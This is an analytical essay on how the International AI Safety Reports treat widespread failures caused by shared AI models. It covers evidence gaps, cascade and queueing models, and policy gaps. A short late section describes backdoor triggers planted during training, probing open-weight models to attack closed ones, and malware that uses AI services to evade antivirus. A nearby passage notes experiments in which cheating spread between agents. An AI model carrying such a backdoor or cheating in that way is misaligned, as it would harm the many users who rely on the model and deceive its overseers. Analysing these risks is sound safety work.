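Four works support the 2025 Report's paragraph on widespread failure. Maham and Küspert's *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023) is a policy brief, and *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024), by Yu, Tan and colleagues, is a technical survey. The other two are a 2021 paper on cybersecurity by an author named Jimmy and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024).

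On the evidence gap, Bengio cites Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021) and Hong and colleagues' *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023).

| Source | What Bengio cites it for | What it offers on failures across sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Maham and Küspert | weak points in sectors that share a model | an argument that they are possible |
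| Yu and colleagues | simultaneous failures in several industries | a count of one service's outages |
| Jimmy | attacks through a flaw in a dominant model | little: the subject is cyber threats, and AI as a defence |
| U.S. Department of the Treasury | the same attacks | little: the subject is fraud and cybersecurity at financial firms |
| Dempsey and Grotto | incomplete data on vulnerabilities | little: the subject is how to report and manage security flaws |
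| Hong and colleagues | methods for measuring reliability | little: the subject is how reliable AI systems are |

Maham and Küspert argue most directly that a program built on a general-purpose model keeps much of that model's structure, and so inherits flaws that the program's developers may be unable to remove. They cite a list of more than 800 such programs in July 2023, up from 300 in January, and conclude that a fault in one model could affect thousands of them. Their argument is a good reason to think that flaws can spread from a model to the programs built on it. But the 800 programs were built on several models, and the count doesn't show which of them hospitals or banks relied on.

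Maham and Küspert's most dramatic examples are a power cut and a financial crash, caused by an advanced model that helps manage a grid or automate decisions in financial markets. The power cut doesn't require a shared supplier, because a model that ran a national grid could black out the country even if nobody else used it. They classify both examples as accidents caused by unreliable models. Their "systemic risks" are the concentration of economic power, the spread of developers' values, and change too fast for society to adapt to.

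They also acknowledge the lack of cases, writing that "current incidents need to be extrapolated" because general-purpose models were not yet in critical large-scale use. They start from an incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and have to extrapolate a great deal to reach a national power cut.

Yu and colleagues report that ChatGPT had 173 outages in 2023, about one every two days, and that the worst outage affected users for more than seven hours. This is the most useful observation in the six works, but Bengio doesn't mention it. It is direct evidence that a widely used AI service often failed, though it doesn't show harm across industries because the figures don't include who lost access or what they were using ChatGPT for.

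The survey covers 160 papers and collections of code. It sorts faults into six layers, from the service that customers see down to the hardware, and counts wrong answers as failures along with outages. All six layers are inside the AI system, so they don't include effects on organizations that depend on it, such as a bank that can't approve loans because its AI supplier is down. The survey therefore supports the claim that AI systems have flaws much better than the claim that those flaws "could lead to simultaneous failures".

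The U.S. Department of the Treasury based its report on 42 interviews with banks, technology companies and others in late 2023. The report explicitly left out financial stability. Most interviewees from financial institutions said successful attacks so far had mainly relied on tricking people or faking identities. In one case, fraudsters posed as a company's chief financial officer and got an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million. Such fraud exploits a person's trust and doesn't require a flaw in a model that banks share.

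Some of the Treasury's findings count against the adoption step, at least for 2023. Financial firms were cautious about generative AI and preferred low-risk uses such as help writing code. Most of the firms interviewed had not used developers' public APIs and instead ran models in their own private part of a cloud. This would have protected them from some API outages, but not from a failure of the cloud or a flaw in the model. The interviews are three years old, and the Treasury did not present them as an authoritative measure of AI use.

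Dempsey and Grotto focus on deliberate attacks. In a summary of their paper, *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dempsey proposes that organisations disclose and manage AI flaws as they do for other software. Their complaint that too many organisations are "oblivious" to these flaws is consistent with Bengio's point about missing data. But even a complete list of flaws would not show how far the damage from each would spread.

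Jimmy's paper came out the year before ChatGPT. His later talk, *Emerging Threats*, has almost the same title and covers ransomware, phishing and ways AI can help defend against them. This evidence is a weak basis for a scenario about a flaw in a dominant AI model.

The weakness probably comes from both the research available at the time and Bengio's choice of sources. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) appeared in the month the writing of the 2025 Report ended. It selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and sorted the risks into 13 categories, with 50 contributing sources of risk. It names gaps in knowledge as a key source. A review like this shows which risks researchers worry about, and dozens of papers can discuss a risk that has never occurred.

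This doesn't make Bengio's claim wrong, because "could" means only that a widespread failure is possible. But a reader who sees four references in that paragraph may expect stronger evidence than they contain.

### What a model of a widespread failure would need

A useful model would have to estimate the harm from a failure that has not happened yet. It would need to include:

- which organisations depend on each supplier, directly or through other companies, and for which tasks
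- how often each supplier fails, for how long, and which others fail with it
- how many organisations have a substitute that works, and how quickly they can switch
- how much harm each lost hour does, and how this changes when neighbours are also in trouble

The last item is easy to underestimate. Suppose ten hospitals each receive 10 emergency patients an hour. With an AI model, the staff of each hospital can sort 14 patients an hour by urgency, and without it only 6. If patients can move freely between hospitals, and k hospitals lose the model, the region can sort 140 − 8k patients an hour. It receives 100, so the queue grows by 8k − 40 patients an hour once more than five hospitals are affected. The total waiting time during an outage of t hours is:

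(8k − 40) × t² / 2

| Hospitals without the model | Total waiting time in a six-hour outage |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | none |
| 6 | 144 hours |
| 8 | 432 hours |
| 10 | 720 hours |

The first five hospitals to go down cause no delay because the others have room for their patients. The sixth adds 144 hours of waiting. An outage twice as long causes four times as much waiting, because the queue keeps growing and everyone in it keeps waiting. Multiplying the average delay from one hospital's outage by ten would give zero, when the true figure is 720 hours. In reality, moving patients takes time and even a single outage would cause delays, but multiplying would still give too low a total.

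Failures also spread between sectors, and methods for estimating this existed long before ChatGPT. One is the inoperability input-output model, which engineers adapted from economics. Suppose an AI outage directly stops 20% of banks' work and 10% of hospitals' work. Hospitals also need banks, and banks need hospitals a little:

banks' loss = 20% + 0.05 × hospitals' loss

hospitals' loss = 10% + 0.3 × banks' loss

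Solving the two equations gives a loss of about 21% for banks and 16% for hospitals. The hospitals' loss is more than 1.5 times the direct effect, so a study of hospitals alone would miss more than a third of the loss.

Researchers usually estimate the multipliers from what industries buy from one another. This works reasonably well for steel or electricity, but less well for AI. A hospital may spend very little on a model that its emergency department can't do without, so the multiplier would be much too small.

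Insurers had also tried to model the failure of a cloud provider. *Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, estimated that losing a leading provider for three to six days could cost US businesses up to $15 billion. Bengio is right that no established method existed for AI, but researchers could start from existing methods like this one. They mainly lack the data to use them.

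### The missing numbers

Without better data, even a good model would give a very wide range of answers. Suppose a simple model multiplies estimates of the number of dependent organisations, the hours of failure a year, the share of organisations without a substitute and the cost of an hour of failure. Each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result could be about nine times too high or too low. With an estimate of $100 million a year, the true figure could be anywhere from $11 million to $900 million, and a government could use the estimate to justify almost any budget.

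Some of the data exist but are not public. Developers know which customers send them the most requests, and cloud providers know which developers rent from them, but neither has much reason to tell competitors. OpenAI did not name the infrastructure provider behind its July 2026 outage, so outsiders could not check which other services depended on that provider. EU financial authorities hold registers of banks' technology contracts but publish only the list of suppliers they have designated as critical.

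There is a good argument for some of this secrecy, because a complete map of who depends on whom would also help attackers choose a target. Authorities could avoid the problem by publishing aggregate figures, such as the share of a country's hospitals that use the same model for urgent work. That figure would be very useful even without the hospitals' names.

Other numbers may not exist anywhere. Many of the firms the Treasury interviewed said some of their tools came from a "fourth party", a supplier to their own supplier. The Treasury found that such chains make it increasingly hard to follow where data goes and where AI is used. A survey of banks would therefore miss some of these connections, and regulators would have to question the suppliers too.

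Testing could fill in the figures on substitutes. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. A software firm could block its program's access to a model for ten minutes and record how many hospitals carried on working. However, the survey also found differences between the faults that existing tools simulate and those that occur in practice. Imitating a model that leaves one drug out of one letter in a thousand is much harder than blocking a connection.

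Some work since the 2025 Report has addressed parts of the problem, mainly in finance. It includes the Bank of England's simulations of herding, the Financial Stability Board's proposed indicators, and Nagaraj and Lee's threshold for self-sustaining cascades, which still lacks measurements from real markets. This work could eventually give banks a method and some of the data they need. Hospitals would need their own method and data because they have different suppliers and face a different kind of emergency.

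### What the lack of disasters proves

In the four years that ChatGPT has been available, no known failure of a general-purpose AI model has caused serious harm in several sectors at once, which sceptics can reasonably find reassuring. The 173 outages in 2023 alone are good evidence that an ordinary outage does not cause a disaster.

They are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If disasters happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). Over four years, this gives:

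| Average frequency of a disaster | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| once a year | 2% |
| once every two years | 14% |
| once a decade | 67% |
| once a century | 96% |

Four years without a disaster almost rule out a rate of one a year, but they hardly help to distinguish one a decade from one a century. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally likely should now put the chance of one a decade at 41%, down from 50%, which is only slightly reassuring. A decision about backups may well depend on which rate is right.

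The record is even less reassuring because dependence on the models has grown. Maham and Küspert wrote in 2023 that the models were not yet in critical large-scale use, so there was little for an outage to disrupt. If the risk had doubled every year along with dependence, the four years would provide only as much evidence as 1.9 years at the current level. With a current rate of one disaster a year, the chance of having seen none so far would then be about 15%, compared with 2% if the risk had been constant.

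But people who expect a disaster can't treat the lack of one as support. A harmless technology would produce the same record, and a warning that stays as strong however long nothing goes wrong is of little use to anyone setting a budget. One way to test the warning is to compare how often smaller failures of different sizes happen. Suppose 100 AI outages a year affect at least ten organisations each. If each tenfold increase in size makes outages ten times as rare, one that affects at least 10,000 organisations will happen about once a decade. If each increase makes them a hundred times as rare, it will happen about once in 10,000 years.

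Regulators could find out which pattern is closer to the truth by recording how many organisations each outage affected, how many had a working backup and how long the others went without service. Several years of these records could strengthen or weaken the case for a second supplier without anyone having to wait for a disaster.

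## What the 2026 edition kept and left out

The 2026 Report has no outage records of this kind, and its chapter on systemic risks has only two sections, on labour markets and human autonomy. The central claim of the earlier warning appears in the chapter on risk management, under the heading "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure". It takes up two paragraphs, compared with nine in 2025, and is not in the executive summary.

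### The reasons for a narrower scope

The focus on emerging risks is meant to complement the work of the UN's scientific panel. In his foreword, Bengio gives another reason for it, which is that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The change followed "extensive consultation", but he does not say what the people he consulted thought about each subject. A note on the scope gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but not market concentration, as examples of what the 2025 Report also covered.

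Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes in another foreword that the edition reviews impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power". The edition has a section on each of the first two but none on the third. He may have been referring to scattered remarks, such as the point that AI could shift income from workers to the shareholders of companies that develop or use it.

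Shared failures fit the edition's definition of systemic risks. They also meet the criterion of high uncertainty, since nobody has an established way to model them. They fit less well with a focus on the frontier of AI capabilities, because a hospital can lose access to a three-year-old model as easily as to the newest one. But people can also become emotionally dependent on a fairly simple chatbot, and the edition covers AI companions at some length, so the frontier criterion does not fully explain why it left out shared failures.

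Two shorter reports came out between the full editions. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in October, focuses on new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems, according to its foreword. The foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, introduces developments in risk management and technical safeguards. Neither foreword mentions market concentration. The updates were meant to cover important recent developments, so its absence could simply mean that little had changed.

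### What the two paragraphs claim

According to Bengio and colleagues, applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. The 2025 Report was more cautious, stating only that flaws "could lead to" simultaneous failures. The 2026 passage is shorter and more firmly worded, but it describes no failure that has happened.

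They also say these applications affect billions of users, while the edition's introduction puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI at almost one billion. The larger figure may include patients and bank customers who never use a model themselves, or it may count the same person once per application. Either way, the larger figure does not show how many people a single fault would affect.

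A chart next to the passage shows that 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. (The caption lists 12.3% for the rest of the world, but the other two figures leave only 11.3%.) A model can count as notable because researchers cite it often or because it cost more than $1 million to train. The chart is therefore weak evidence of dependence. A country could produce two thirds of the models and still have dozens of developers, each with a small share of the customers.

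The passage is more useful on why a shared fault is hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues point out that repairing a model after release disrupts its users' work. Suppose a developer corrects the fault that leaves blood thinners out of discharge letters, and the correction also changes the letters' layout. Fifty software firms may then have to retest their programs, and some will ask for a delay, even though the developer can send the correction to every hospital at once.

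The 2026 edition also mentions that models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. This fits the studies of correlated errors described earlier.

The same section also argues that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it falls on other people, which helps explain why developers might spend too little on preventing such failures. Suppose an outage would cost a developer $1 million in refunds and lost sales, and cost hospitals and patients $20 million. Spending $5 million on spare capacity to prevent it would be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Hospitals could pay extra for a more reliable service, but patients have no contract with the developer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with fake intimate images rather than outages.

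### Evidence in other chapters

Some of the edition's best evidence on concentration is in chapters about other subjects. Computing for a leading training run now costs about $500 million, and forecasts for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. The first step of the four-step argument, that only a few companies can afford to supply leading models, is therefore at least as well supported as it was in 2025.

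Bengio and colleagues also describe two techniques that help smaller developers. One is spreading training over several data centres, which reduces the need for a single huge one. The other is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the answers of a more powerful one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation could give hospitals more developers to choose from but not much more variety, because a model that learns from another's answers may also learn its mistakes.

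The 2026 edition cites an estimate that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. A company with 40% would add 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by itself. Bengio and colleagues use the estimate to show that leading companies can get enough chips to keep training larger models, not to measure market concentration.

The section on manipulation indicates shared use better than the chart of notable models does. It reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier. If almost a billion people used general-purpose AI, roughly 70% of them used one company's product. The two figures may not count users in the same way, and many people use several chatbots. Both figures also cover individuals, so they don't show how many hospitals or banks depend on OpenAI.

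Some of the evidence suggests that an outage would be less dangerous in hospitals than the passage on single points of failure implies. AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely. The edition also describes current general-purpose systems as too unreliable for diagnosing real patients. If so, the healthcare applications that rely on a few models probably do more paperwork than diagnosis.

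Dependence on cloud providers has almost disappeared from the series. The 2026 Report notes that some developers train models on rented computers, and it lists cloud providers among the companies that can help manage risks. It does not give cloud market shares or discuss cloud outages. The report covers evidence from before December 2025, which left little time to add the Amazon and Cloudflare outages of that October and November.

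### Agents built on the same model

The section on reliability extends the warning to AI agents. Bengio and colleagues write that agents may fail together if they share a base model or use the same tools. A hospital with agents from two developers could therefore get the same wrong answer from both if they look up medicines in the same faulty database.

They give the example of a lead agent that divides a review of research papers among five others, each of which makes a serious mistake 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 41% of the reviews contain at least one. If the agents always fail together, only 10% of the reviews contain mistakes, but in those all five parts are wrong. A shared model can therefore produce more reviews without any mistakes when the work is divided into separate parts. It is worse when the agents check one another. If each agent misses a given mistake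 10% of the time, five independent agents would all miss it once in 100,000 times, while five that always fail together would miss it once in ten.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of correlated failures among deployed agents is limited. Vaid's November 2026 experiments later showed that cheating can spread between agents that see each other's work, but the experiments took place in a test environment and measured imitation rather than simultaneous faults.

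### Hidden flaws and stolen access

In a box on attacks against AI systems, Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could deliberately create a shared flaw by tampering with a model during its development. The attacker could insert a backdoor, a trigger that makes the finished model behave differently. If hospitals in ten cities used that model, the attacker could set off the same behaviour in all of them without breaking into any hospital's computers. A small group could therefore gain covert influence over a model that millions of people use, which connects the worry about shared failures to the worry about power.

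Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice. Some researchers expect ordinary security measures to be enough.

According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers may also be able to find weaknesses in a closed model by studying a similar open-weight one, because they can test the open-weight model without anyone monitoring them.

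Dependence on a few suppliers can also create a single point of failure for criminals. Security researchers have found experimental malware that uses an AI service while it runs to generate code meant to evade antivirus programs. Current models are too large to hide inside the malware, so it loses this ability if the provider suspends the attacker's account.

### Critical infrastructure and human skills

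Bengio and colleagues discuss power grids, financial systems and cloud platforms mainly as places where an AI system that escaped human control could do serious damage. Like the power cut that Maham and Küspert describe, this danger does not require a shared supplier. A model that a thousand hospitals use to write letters could fail in all of them without access to any critical machinery.

The chapter on societal resilience comes closer to the earlier warning because it covers damage that spreads from one sector to another. Its example is Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. The hurricane involved neither AI nor a shared supplier, but it gives a real example of what the 2025 Report's section described only in general terms. It also shows why a hospital's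 own recovery plan may not be enough if a supplier it depends on has not recovered.

The section on human autonomy includes evidence about fallbacks, although Bengio and colleagues do not connect it to outages. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. If that result holds more widely, a hospital's manual fallback gets worse while the AI is working well, and the decline shows only when the AI stops. One study of tumour detection is not enough to establish that the same happens with discharge letters.

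In another experiment, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A hospital that requires doctors to fill in a form for every AI mistake they find may therefore catch fewer of them.

### What a change of scope can show

The missing section does not imply that the risk has fallen, or that it is unlikely or minor. Bengio and colleagues state that their chapter on risks is "not an exhaustive survey", and that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. The 2026 edition also dropped the section on copyright, and few people would conclude from this that the disputes over training data had ended.

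The edition's only direct statement about the trend is that wider adoption across sectors "has expanded the potential points of failure", in the update at the end of the section on institutional challenges. This points towards more risk, but the edition has no count of actual failures.

The stated change of scope is a simpler explanation for the omission than pressure from companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 Report, but they had also reviewed the 2025 Report, which included the full section, so the omission is not good evidence of such pressure.

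The drawback of this change is that single points of failure no longer get the discussion of evidence gaps, possible remedies and challenges for policymakers that each section in the chapter on risks includes. The 2026 edition also has no direct equivalent of the 2025 Report's statement that nobody has an established method for modelling them. The closest is a remark in the chapter on resilience that evidence is particularly sparse on how AI interacts with financial, educational and healthcare systems. A government deciding what research to fund would find the 2025 edition more helpful on this subject.

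### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence could not fill the gap immediately. Its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), came out in July, five months after the 2026 Report. UN News (2026) lists economic implications and "security, systems and environmental implications" among the assessment's subjects. Either could include shared failures.

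The Next Web's article on the launch (2026) reports that concentration is the panel's central worry and that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment, Global Cooperation* describes a related concern, that the benefits of investment in AI are going to a small number of companies and countries. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in remarks published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely determine how fast AI develops and in which direction.

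These concerns are about power and access rather than shared failures. If twenty companies with separate data centres split the two countries' 90%, a technical fault at one would leave the other nineteen running. But a country can be a single point of failure for political reasons. If its government blocked exports of AI services, hospitals abroad could lose access to several developers' services at once, and a second supplier from the same country would not help.

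Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's broader plans for AI would entrench the concentration that the panel describes. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A count of the essential services in each country that rely on the same model would be more useful for the warning about shared failures than another estimate of national computing power.
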